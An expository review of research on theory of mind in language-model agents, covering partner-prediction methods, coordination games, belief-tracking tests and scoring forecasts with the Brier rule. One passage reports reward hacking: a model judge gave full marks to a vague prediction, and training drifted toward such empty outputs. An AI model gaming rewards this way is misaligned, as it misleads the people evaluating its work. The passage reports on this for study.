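In an early study, *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) gave each agent in a team task a written record of only its own knowledge of the world. The record reduced some of the agents' systematic errors, and the researchers suggested extending it to what teammates knew.

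In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) had language models use notes about other players in Guandan, a Chinese card game in which two teams of two compete to get rid of their cards. A player sometimes has more than 80 legal moves, and the models mostly picked from the first five listed, so a separately trained program first drew up a shortlist of moves. In a first-order note, the model inferred which cards the others might hold and how they tended to play. A second-order note added what opponents might think the model was planning.

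Both kinds of note raised the average score for six of the seven models. The exception, Baichuan2-13B, dropped from 1.12 points per round (the maximum is 4) to 0.85 with first-order notes and 0.94 with second-order ones. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 1.26 to 1.39 with first-order notes and 2.17 with second-order ones. Most of its improvement came against the strong game-playing program Danzero+, to which it lost by 2.97 points per round without notes and by 0.88 with second-order ones. Yim and colleagues call this comparable to Danzero+, but GPT-4 Turbo still lost on average, and its shortlist relied on what the Danzero program had learned. As with the coaching notes in SOTOPIA-TOM, some of the benefit may also come from the extra chance to think.

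Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added a logic check. Three agents deliver food, medicine and security to city districts, which lose health when their stocks run low. Each agent can write one private note about what its teammates will probably do and another about its own view of the situation. A language model translates the second note into logical statements, and a solver checks them for contradictions. If the solver finds one, the agent gets an explanation and can revise the note, with up to three attempts in all.

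GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without notes. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with notes on both its partners and its own beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B did best with partner notes alone, but worse when it also had to write down its own beliefs. Less capable models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated badly as a result.

A solver can reject a note that says a district has both 30 units of food and none, but it will miss a false note that contradicts nothing else, such as one that still places Ana's cup on the table after Paul has moved it. In this system, the solver also didn't directly check the notes about teammates.

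The task may not reward good predictions much either. Each agent carries a different resource, so the food agent's best route depends mainly on where food is short. It can use its teammates' reports about districts it can't see, but it has little need to know where the medicine agent will go next.

### Hypotheses that have to predict

If an agent writes down a mistaken belief, the note can mislead it for a whole game. The agent in *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) relies on an idea about a partner only as long as it keeps predicting what the partner does.

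One of its tests is a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors in which two players walk around a map, collect items that stand for the three moves, and then duel. Neither can see what the other has collected. The agent repeats these steps from duel to duel:

1. It reads its record of past duels and its five best earlier hypotheses, and writes a new one, such as "the opponent always plays Rock".
2. It uses each hypothesis separately to predict the opponent's next move.
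3. After the duel, each hypothesis gets a reward *r* of 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong.
4. The hypothesis's value *V* then changes to *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*).
5. When a value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis and stops writing new ones. Until then, it uses the newest.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 has a value of 1 − 0.7ⁿ after *n* correct predictions in a row. Its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, so it takes four correct predictions to pass the threshold. A wrong prediction then cuts it to 0.23. Even a hypothesis at the maximum of 1 falls to 0.4 after a wrong prediction, so one is always enough to make the agent consider alternatives again. Older results also count for less over time, which is useful if the opponent changes strategy. ROTE, which scored Python programs as explanations of an agent's behaviour, gave old and new actions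 equal weight.

The table compares average rewards for GPT-4 agents and for OPRE, an older kind of agent trained on the games. PlanReAct is Hypothetical Minds without the steps above, so it is the fairest comparison. Reflexion reviews its own past results but doesn't test hypotheses about the partner.

| Game and partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: always plays Rock | 50.5 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 0.2 |
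| Rock, Paper, Scissors: beats the agent's last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | −3.5 | −0.1 |
| Cooking: skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 292.6 | 21.5 |
| Cooking: unhelpful partner | 426.8 | 292.6 | 398.1 | 62.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 33.9 | 37.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 | 87.2 | 102.5 |

Each figure averages only about five episodes, so the 2-point difference in the second row means little. The large gap against constant Rock is more convincing. The agent did relatively poorly against a partner who always cooperates, which Cross and colleagues attribute partly to inefficient walking. It often crossed the map for items it could have picked up nearby.

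Cross and colleagues removed parts of the agent in the Rock, Paper, Scissors game to find out which ones mattered. Asking the model for its hypothesis and its plan in separate calls worked better than asking for everything at once. Testing the hypotheses improved rewards further, and showing the model its best earlier hypotheses helped most against the opponent that beats the agent's last move. The agent benefited most from keeping any old hypotheses instead of only the newest, and keeping more than three added little. GPT-4 could find the right explanation by reasoning alone, but not reliably.

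Another version kept the scoring but dropped the questions about the opponent's strategy. It did well against opponents that adapt but badly against fixed ones. Against an opponent that always played Rock, it only had to keep playing Paper, but it wrote a long general plan that included some randomness after each win.

With GPT-4, the method cost about $10 per 1,000-step episode, compared with $4 for PlanReAct. Developers also have to explain the rules of the game to the agent and decide which behaviour the hypotheses should predict. Until the agent finds a good hypothesis, it earns about nothing or loses, so it needs to meet the same partner many times.

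### From an action back to a goal

Inverse planning works out which goals and beliefs would explain someone's actions, the reverse of planning actions to reach a goal.

Suppose Ana comes out of the pantry, and the robot thinks she is equally likely to want her cup, which she believes is on the kitchen table, or her phone, which is in the hall. She takes a step towards the kitchen. The robot assumes she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted the cup and 0.2 if she wanted the phone. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she wants the cup:

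*P*(cup | step) = *P*(step | cup) × *P*(cup) / [*P*(step | cup) × *P*(cup) + *P*(step | phone) × *P*(phone)]

= (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

To predict Ana's next action, the robot has to average over both goals, weighting each by its probability, which is now 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the phone. If she would walk on to the table with probability 0.9 when she wants the cup and 0.3 when she wants the phone, the probability that she walks on is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Before her first step, when the two goals were equally likely, it was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If she does walk on, the probability that she wants the cup rises to 0.72/0.78, or about 92%.

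The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 come from a model of Ana as a fairly sensible planner. A common assumption is that she chooses an action with probability proportional to *e*^*Q*, where *Q* measures how well the action serves her goal. If the step towards the kitchen scores 1.39 higher than her only alternative, it is about four times as likely (*e*^1.39 ≈ 4), so its probability is 0.8.

Researchers usually write such models by hand for each situation. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a system called LIRAS. The system takes a written description of a scene, a series of images of someone moving through it, and a question about that person. Google's small model Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the description into formal rules for the environment and a list of possible goals, beliefs and costs. It also reads the images square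 by square. An ordinary program then uses Bayesian inference to calculate the probability of each answer.

Ying and colleagues compared the answers with people's judgments about the same scenes, such as a student looking for a food truck or a player collecting keys and gems in a maze. Averaged over nine measures, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.77 for LIRAS, 0.63 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and 0.17 for Gemini alone. o3 was slightly ahead of LIRAS on three of the nine measures. When Gemini wrote the formal models but then answered the questions itself, the correlation was only 0.24, so most of the improvement over Gemini alone came from the calculation.

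LIRAS also adjusted its predictions when the rules changed. In one maze, people thought a player was most likely heading for gem B when each key opened only one door. When a key could open every door of its colour, they thought gems A and B were about equally likely. LIRAS's predictions changed in the same way, while the other models picked B.

These scores measure agreement with people watching the scene, and spectators can be wrong about what a player will do next. The calculation also depends on the list of goals. If Ana is going to the kitchen to close a window and the list contains only the cup and the phone, the robot will still become more and more certain that she wants the cup. Assuming that people choose efficiently also causes errors, since language models already tend to expect people to be too rational. LIRAS works only in grid-like scenes with clearly stated rules, and it can't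 yet handle competing agents properly.

### Thinking one step too far

If the partner is also predicting what the agent will do, the agent has to decide how many levels of prediction to consider. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this with agents that reason at three levels. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's move and chooses the best reply. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1.

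In their simplest game, two agents choose A or B at the same time and earn 5 points each if their choices differ. Each sees what the other chose last time. Suppose both have just chosen A.

| Agent | What it expects from its partner | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | will choose A again | B |
| Order 1 | will switch to B | A |
| Order 2 | will choose A again, expecting the agent to switch | B |

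An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent therefore choose differently and score. But if an order-2 agent meets an order-0 partner, both switch to B, and in the next round both switch back to A, because the order-2 agent has overestimated its partner, which isn't predicting anything. Over 15 rounds, these pairs earned 0 of 75 points, while two agents tossing coins would have averaged 37.5. Every pair whose depths differed by one earned all 75.

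Two order-0 agents also earned 0, so thinking less doesn't solve the problem by itself. To succeed, one agent must stay while the other switches. Orders 0 and 2 make the same choice here, so each succeeds with an order-1 partner but they fail together. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, pairs whose orders differed by one delivered a soup in 44–51 time steps on average, compared with 84–100 for the other pairs, where 100 means failure.

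Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. The agent simulates an order-0, an order-1 and an order-2 partner, uses each to predict the real partner's next move, and counts each one's mistakes. One version always uses the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes so far. Another multiplies a simulated partner's weight by *e*⁻¹ (about 0.37) after each mistake and chooses among the three at random according to their weights.

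With partners of fixed depth, both versions averaged at least 70 points. The version that relies on the best record earned 70 with an order-1 partner because it lost one round before correcting its first guess. Two copies of this version earned 0 together because they kept making the same corrections at the same time. Two copies of the random version averaged 68.

Reasoning depth matters less when several actions would work. Mu and colleagues also tried the game with three options, two of which fit any choice the partner makes, and had the model choose more randomly. Pairs with mismatched depths then earned between 41 and 66 points, while one matched pair earned only 47, less than the 50 expected from random choice. All the language-model agents in the study ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and the harness fixed how deeply each one reasoned, whereas real partners may not keep to a fixed depth.

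### Trying out the future first

An agent could run a simulation instead of reasoning about what will happen. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether agents can use a world model, a program that takes the current state and a possible action and returns the resulting state. At each step, the agent could either act or try an action in the world model first.

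In four tasks, including crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes into place, the world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. The table shows results for five of the nine models, averaged over these tasks.

| Model | Episodes with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
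| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |

Success fell for six of the nine models, and it fell further when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting. Many agents repeatedly simulated and planned without making progress. Episodes with more simulations failed more often, though that may be partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard.

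Agents often used the simulator to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could make them more confident in it. Qian and colleagues recommend proposing several possibilities, simulating each, and choosing the one that best fits what the agent observes. Hypothetical Minds uses a similar method with its hypotheses.

None of these tasks involved a partner. The robot would also need a model of what Ana does in the meantime to simulate fetching the cup, and that model would often be wrong. These agents didn't reliably act better even when they had a correct prediction available, which was also true of Llama 3 when it had its opponent's next move.

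### Asking a whole group to think about each other

A prompt can also ask agents to consider their partners without giving them a method for doing so. Riedl (2025) tried this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others chose. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

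Ten agents whose numbers must add up to a target will miss most targets if they all reason the same way. If they always pick the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach 237. To reach it, some have to settle on 23 and others on 24, without being able to agree on who picks which.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting with the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a personality for each agent, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personalities and added instructions to think about what others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

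Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts, but with the last one, agents settled into more distinct roles, such as consistently guessing lower than the others. Riedl also measured how much information the current guesses of three agents give about the group's next error. After correction for chance, this was close to zero with the first two prompts and clearly above zero with the last, so the groups had become more predictable.

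*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes this as moving a group from chaos to stability, though a stable group can still miss its target. Groups succeeded more often when their members' guesses both shared information and complemented each other. Riedl estimates that the prompt raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points by making guesses more complementary, but the margin of error just reaches zero. The prompt also told agents to adapt their guesses to each other, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from thinking about others.

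Some agents thought about the others but misunderstood the game. One expected its teammates to "flank me with 8 and 10", closing in on the number from both sides. But the game adds the guesses together, and that plan suits a game where each agent tries to hit the target alone. Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search with feedback that depended on everyone's guesses.

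### When asking for a prediction helps

Asking an agent to predict what its partner will do has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. The five experiments discussed here differ in what the agent could see of its partner and in whether its predictions were tested.

| Experiment | What the agent saw of its partner | Were predictions tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a partner who takes turns | every move | no | matched 80% of choices, up from 50% |
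| Hypothetical Minds against constant Rock | the result of every duel | yes | reward of 50.5, compared with 15.6 |
| Choosing A or B with adaptive depth | every move | yes | at least 70 of 75 points with fixed-depth partners |
| Household chores | what happened in the same room | no | fewer tasks completed in 15 of 16 comparisons |
| Group guessing game | only whether the total was too high or low | no | no significant change in success |

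Predictions clearly helped in the three experiments where an agent met the same simple partner repeatedly and saw the outcome each time. GPT-4 didn't need to test its predictions systematically, because the pattern was obvious after a few rounds. In the household, the partner was often out of sight, and most predictions were wrong to begin with.

The table can't separate the effect of testing predictions from the effect of having an easy partner, because in both experiments with tested predictions the agent also met its partners repeatedly. The reduced versions of Hypothetical Minds give a better comparison because they played the same opponents with the same language model. The versions that tested their hypotheses earned more, so testing helps at least when the agent sees enough of the other players' behavior to check its hypotheses. None of these studies tried hypothesis testing in the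 household setting.

Testing hypotheses about a partner would be difficult in one setting, where each household agent chose only eight or nine actions per episode. Even if the robot saw everything its partner did, a hypothesis that needs four correct predictions in a row would not pass the threshold until the work was half done. But a robot that lives with Ana for months could carry its hypotheses over from one day to the next and test them on hundreds of her actions.

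The more an agent loses by acting on a wrong prediction, the more accurate its predictions need to be. If acting on a correct prediction gains *G* and acting on a wrong one loses *C*, an agent that is right with probability *p* should act on its prediction only if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. In the household's ordinary runs, the best agent correctly predicted its partner's complete action 23.2% of the time. Acting on such predictions is worthwhile only if a correct one gains more than about 3.3 times what a wrong one loses (0.768/0.232). With the light balls, an agent loses much less by making a mistake, so acting on even poor predictions could be worthwhile.

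An agent can also limit the harm from its mistakes. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that robots treat predictions about a partner as hypotheses and confirm them by observation before acting on them. For example, a robot that expects the human to move the plant can start on the candle, but it should look in the hallway before reporting that the job is finished.

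## Why a fluent account of a partner can be wrong

Suppose the robot writes a note while Ana is still in the pantry: "Ana expects the kitchen to be as she left it. She will want her tea things and may be surprised to find something missing." The note is sensible, but it doesn't include a prediction of what she will do first, and it would fit almost anyone who had left a kitchen for a minute. A reader might still conclude from it that the robot understands her.

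### Likely text and likely behaviour

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Each time, it receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word actually comes next, so training produces a good forecaster of what people write. If people put the kettle on in 600 of 1,000 written scenes where someone returns to a kitchen, a model that gives the kettle 60% has learned this pattern perfectly. But if Ana always feeds the cat first, the model will be wrong about her until something in its prompt mentions the cat.

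Developers then train the model further, partly on answers that people or other models rate highly. A rater can tell whether an account of Ana is clear and sensible but rarely finds out what she did next. This training can therefore favour convincing accounts over accurate ones, though it is unclear how much this contributes to bad forecasts.

The choice of reward affects what a model gains from learning to predict. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compared two ways of training small models to predict what they would observe after an action. One taught them to reproduce the exact text of the next observation, while the other rewarded predictions that were close in meaning to the real observation. The second method measured closeness with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

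In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, Qwen2.5-7B completed 13.0% of tasks before training, 2.8% after training to predict exact text and 32.6% after training to predict meaning. Both methods used the same records of play, but only the second let the model reason before predicting, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Most of the predictions were also about objects and tools, not partners.

### Explanations that may do no work

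Each token a model writes depends only on the text before it. If the robot names Ana's next action and then explains why she will do it, the explanation can't have influenced the prediction. An explanation that comes first can influence the prediction, but the model might have predicted the same thing without it. To find out, an evaluator has to change the explanation and see whether the prediction changes.

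Talking more about a partner is not a sign of better reasoning either. In the household experiment, asking agents for predictions made them mention their partner far more often, but they completed fewer tasks.

Explanations are easier to check when an evaluator knows why the partner acted. In *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025), a model watches games of Rock, Paper, Scissors, names the strategies in play and gives its reasons. If the players are programs, an evaluator can compare both the names and the reasons with the programs' rules. Ana can't make that comparison because she has no such rules to look up.

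### Forecasts that nothing could contradict

The forecast "She may be surprised to find something missing" fits if Ana frowns, opens a cupboard or asks the robot where her cup is, and the word "may" means it isn't wrong if she does none of these. The robot can't use such a forecast to decide whether to fetch the cup, but someone grading it afterwards could easily count it as correct.

Researchers often have another language model grade the predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning* tried this with the much larger Qwen3-235B as judge. The judge received the prediction and the real observation, with instructions to give 1.0 only if the prediction contained all the important task-related information, and 0 otherwise.

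In a published example, an agent about to walk to a kitchen countertop predicted that the next observation would describe what was on the countertop or mention anything special about it. The actual observation listed an apple, bread, knives, a potato and several other items. The prediction included none of them, but the judge gave it a score of 1.0.

A model in training gradually shifts towards whatever output earns the reward, including empty predictions that a judge accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking. The table shows the share of tasks that models completed after training with different rewards, in ALFWorld and in the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench.

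| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | Tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Judge, 0 or 1 | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Similarity of meaning | 32.6% | 38.8% |

We can't tell from one bad grade how often the judge was fooled, but the table shows that its grades were nearly useless for training and in one case harmful. The similarity measure could also have been fooled, so two people checked the predictions by a strict standard. They accepted 11% of the ALFWorld predictions before training on similarity and 67% after. In tau2-bench, where the model sometimes had to predict a simulated customer's reply, the share rose from 13% to 61%.

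SynchToM and SOTOPIA-TOM, the tests of mistaken users and workplace secrets, also rely on model judges, so some of their scores may reflect how well an answer reads. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid judges by rewarding models for winning games with hidden roles. Training raised the win rate of the small model Qwen3-4B against the much stronger Gemma-3-27B from 33% to 81% in three games, and from 39% to 54% in three games it hadn't trained on. Because the rules determine the winner, fluent writing is rewarded only if it helps a player win. However, a player can win by persuading others as well as by predicting them, so a win rate doesn't measure how accurately a model predicts other players.

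### Familiar stories

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners. *ToMBench* (2024) uses the name for the suspicion that language models pass false-belief tests by relying on incidental cues. When a character puts something down, leaves and comes back, the story's pattern is enough to suggest the old location as the answer.

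The simplest version of this suspicion, that models just react to words such as "thinks", is probably wrong. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out that the stories in *SimpleToM* avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so readers must use common sense to infer that Mary doesn't know about the mould. Models still nearly always recognised what the characters didn't know.

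Sahin and colleagues describe the mismatch detector they found inside language models as "neither rote nor richly adapted" to reasoning about other minds. They caution that their stories have a regular structure, so a method that works on them may not work elsewhere.

A fluent account can also leave out beliefs that matter. *OmniToM* (2026) tests this with 895 stories in which annotators, with help from a language model, identified 22,343 beliefs. When models were given a belief to classify, for instance as true or false, accuracy reached about 86%. When they had to find the beliefs themselves, the best F1 score, which falls when a model misses beliefs or invents them, was about 62%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower one suggests that even a good model's account has gaps. A reader who doesn't know the story as well as the annotators may not notice them.

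A causal model of belief and action would avoid these problems. The same model would predict someone's action from their beliefs and desires in any setting, and infer from an action the beliefs and desires that could explain it.

### Fruit, films and GPT-4o

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked for such a causal model in three studies, reported in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They ran the tests in November 2024 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

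The first study tested whether GPT-4o's predictions follow the principles people use. GPT-4o had to predict which of two containers a character named Jason would open. Jason stands in a room beside a closed box, and a covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The 243 versions covered every combination of nine pairs of beliefs, three sets of tastes and nine pairs of real contents.

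Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. This holds for 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so "box" is the right answer about 85% of the time. Muchovej and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket" with those from several sets of rules. One set took account of Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, and the others left out at least one of these. GPT-4o's answers matched the full set best. They matched a rule that always predicts "box" less well, so GPT-4o must sometimes have predicted "basket" when Jason had good reason to cross the room.

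In the second study, the character is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Film genres replace the fruits, and waiting replaces walking. Every fruit problem has an exact film counterpart with the same answer under the rules, so a model that reasons from general principles should give the same answer to both.

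GPT-4o's answers still matched the full set of rules best, but less closely than before. The next best match was a set that ignores beliefs. Muchovej and colleagues also had GPT-4o infer the character's beliefs, desires or both from an action. They then measured how well its answers about fruit predicted its answers about films.

| GPT-4o's answer | Correlation between settings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
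| Next action | 0.48 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Belief | 0.78 | 0.68–0.85 |
| Desire | 0.18 | 0.09–0.27 |
| Belief and desire together | 0.39 | 0.20–0.57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well between settings. GPT-4o might still have had a separate theory for each setting, so the third study tested whether its answers were consistent within one setting.

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's explanations of people's actions were consistent with its predictions. If Jason walked to the basket, for example, they used Bayes' rule to calculate from GPT-4o's predictions which beliefs and desires would send him there, then compared the result with what GPT-4o inferred when asked directly. A more lenient test required only that GPT-4o, given the beliefs and desires it had inferred, predict the action it had just explained. It would fail this test if it said Jason went to the basket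 because he likes both fruits, but predicted that a person who likes both would open the box. GPT-4o fell well short of consistency on both tests, with fruit and with films. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it can predict people's actions reasonably well in a simple setting without having a unified theory of how minds produce behaviour.

The result from the film festival is open to doubt because Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules, not with people who had done both tasks. The rules treat waiting an extra 85 minutes and walking 50 steps alike, but the wait is a much greater burden, and some people would choose differently because of it. The third study is harder to dismiss because it compares GPT-4o only with itself.

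Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to perform similarly, but they tested only this one, which isn't a reasoning model and is now old.

### Newer models: ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, tested 28 models released since May 2024. Each model plays a game with one teammate against two opponents. It reads who enters and leaves a room and who moves which object between closed containers, then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the answer, the model can tell someone what is in a container, ask someone what is in one, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, while passing has no penalty.

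Telling the teammate the truth takes half a point off the score. This is worthwhile if the teammate has to answer and has a false belief, because the answer then earns 1 point instead of 0. If the teammate already believes the truth, the half point is wasted. The model therefore has to act on what the teammate believes, and it gets no points for describing that belief well.

When models had to choose without writing anything first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, though the most recent ones matched human players at judging what others knew. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task. The ten human players came from online channels about AI alignment, so Ackerman uses their scores only to show that people can do the tasks.

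To find out why models failed without written reasoning, Ackerman tested some of the more capable ones on two variants of the task. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but had models answer a question about it instead of taking an action.

| What the model had to judge | Action, from the story | Action, from the list | Answer to a question |
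|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its own knowledge may be out of date | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether the teammate knows the contents or has a false belief | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Whether the player is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | – |

In the third row, the models answered a Sally-Anne question about a teammate's false belief almost perfectly but chose the right action only 64.3% of the time, when always choosing the same action would score 50%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models identified the teammate's belief and then ignored it, because the two figures cover different cases. Many of the wrong actions were needless messages to a teammate who was already right. A model that tells its teammate the answer whenever it can would do well in the false-belief cases without considering what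 the teammate believes.

The models understood the game well enough to choose correctly when given the list of everyone's beliefs. Ackerman concludes that they were bad at tracking those beliefs in a form they could use to decide. Written reasoning helps because a model can produce something like the list for itself. So in this game, the text a model writes before acting contributes to the action, unlike an explanation added afterwards.

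The models that did well without written reasoning also seem to have tracked beliefs. They became less accurate when a player's beliefs changed more often, such as when a belief became false and then true again, but extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect.

Models had the most trouble recognizing what they didn't know. In some cases, the model leaves a room where others stay behind, then has to name the contents of a container. Someone may have moved the contents since the model left, so Ackerman counts asking the teammate as correct. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance in these cases.

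The scoring makes that result a little less clear. Asking guarantees half a point, while passing earns 1 point if nobody has moved the object and nothing if somebody has, so a player who thinks the chance of a move is below 50% should pass. But the models also did badly when Ackerman simply asked what they knew, with no points at stake, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. An agent with this weakness could correctly explain that its partner's information is out of date and then rely on its own old copy of a file.

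*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) also found a divide between newer and weaker models, using a two-player coordination game in which both players, only one or neither knows who the other is. Only frontier models coped with all three versions. Weaker models failed systematically when one or both players didn't know who the other was.

### Scoring what the agent expected

An evaluator can ignore the explanation and check the forecast. This takes four precautions.

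- The agent records its forecast before the partner acts, so it can't adjust the forecast to the outcome.
- Only the partner's next action counts, as under the strict scoring in the household study.
- The forecast has to beat a simple rule based on how often the partner took each action in the past. In the fruit problem, an agent that always answers "box" is right 85% of the time without considering Jason's beliefs.
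- The agent gives a probability for each possible action. "May take the plate" becomes 30% or 70%, and the evaluator can score either.

The Brier score is a common way to score probabilities. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. In its simplest form, it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

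Suppose a partner takes the plate from the table 70% of the time.

| Forecast | Score if the partner takes it | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a partner takes the plate 70% of the time, an agent that is certain it will and an agent that gives it a 70% chance both predict correctly 70% of the time. Under the Brier score, the second agent does better, and the first does worse than an agent that always says 50%.

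If the true frequency is *q*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term measures how unpredictable the partner is, which the agent can't change. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

An agent can forecast 70% every day just by counting the partner's past actions. Now suppose the partner takes the plate 90% of the time when the dishwasher is empty and 50% of the time when it is full, and that it is empty on half the days and full on the other half. An agent that forecasts 90% and 50% accordingly has an average score of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17, compared with 0.21 for forecasting 70% every day. This improvement is the evidence that the agent has learned something about how this partner responds to the situation.

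The improvement is small compared with the chance variation in a single forecast's score, so an evaluator would need about 70 forecasts before the improvement reached twice its standard error. At eight or nine actions per episode, as in one setting of the household study, that is about eight episodes with the same partner. With more than two possible actions, the evaluator adds up the squared errors for all of them. Using this sum for two actions doubles the scores but doesn't change the ranking.

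### Agents that bet on each other

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest that organisations test their agents with forecasts before deploying them. Each agent makes explicit predictions, called "bets", about what the other agents will do, and a separate monitoring program compares the bets with what happens. The less accurate an agent's bets are, the weaker its understanding of its partners.

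One example is a company where three agents work in sequence, including one that manages stock and one that sets prices. The company runs them through many simulated periods, with surges in demand and late deliveries drawn from its purchase records. Before each action, every agent writes one sentence about what it expects each of the others to do. If an agent does well when tested alone but predicts its partners' actions badly, the problem probably lies in its assumptions about them.

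Reid and colleagues propose this but don't report trying it. Their example also shows how easily a forecast can be vague. The stock agent predicts that the pricing agent "may reduce prices to generate additional demand". Reid and colleagues treat this as a wrong assumption, but a monitor couldn't mark it wrong just because prices stayed the same. A monitor could check a forecast such as "80% that the pricing agent cuts the price of this product in its next action" against what the pricing agent did.

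The choice of scoring rule also matters. Reid and colleagues suggest a method like that of Hypothetical Minds, which gives 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Under that rule, an agent that is 51% sure of an action and one that is 99% sure both do best by predicting it, so the monitor can't tell them apart. With a Brier penalty instead, agents would do best by revealing how sure they were.

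Asking for bets may also change what the agents do, as asking for predictions did in the household experiment. To avoid this, an evaluator could give the agent's history to a second copy of the same model, ask that copy for the forecast, and never show it to the working agent. The test would then measure what the model can predict from that history, but not whether the working agent uses such predictions.

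### Whether the explanation matters

If forecasts can be scored directly, it may not matter whether an agent has a theory of mind or gives consistent explanations. Suppose a partner takes a plate 70% of the time because they need it for dinner. One agent forecasts a 70% chance but explains that the partner likes a tidy table. Another gives the right reason but is certain that the partner will take the plate. The first agent's average Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.30. Lower is better, so the agent with the wrong explanation is the better forecaster. GPT-4o's predictions about Jason also followed sensible principles, although its explanations didn't fit them.

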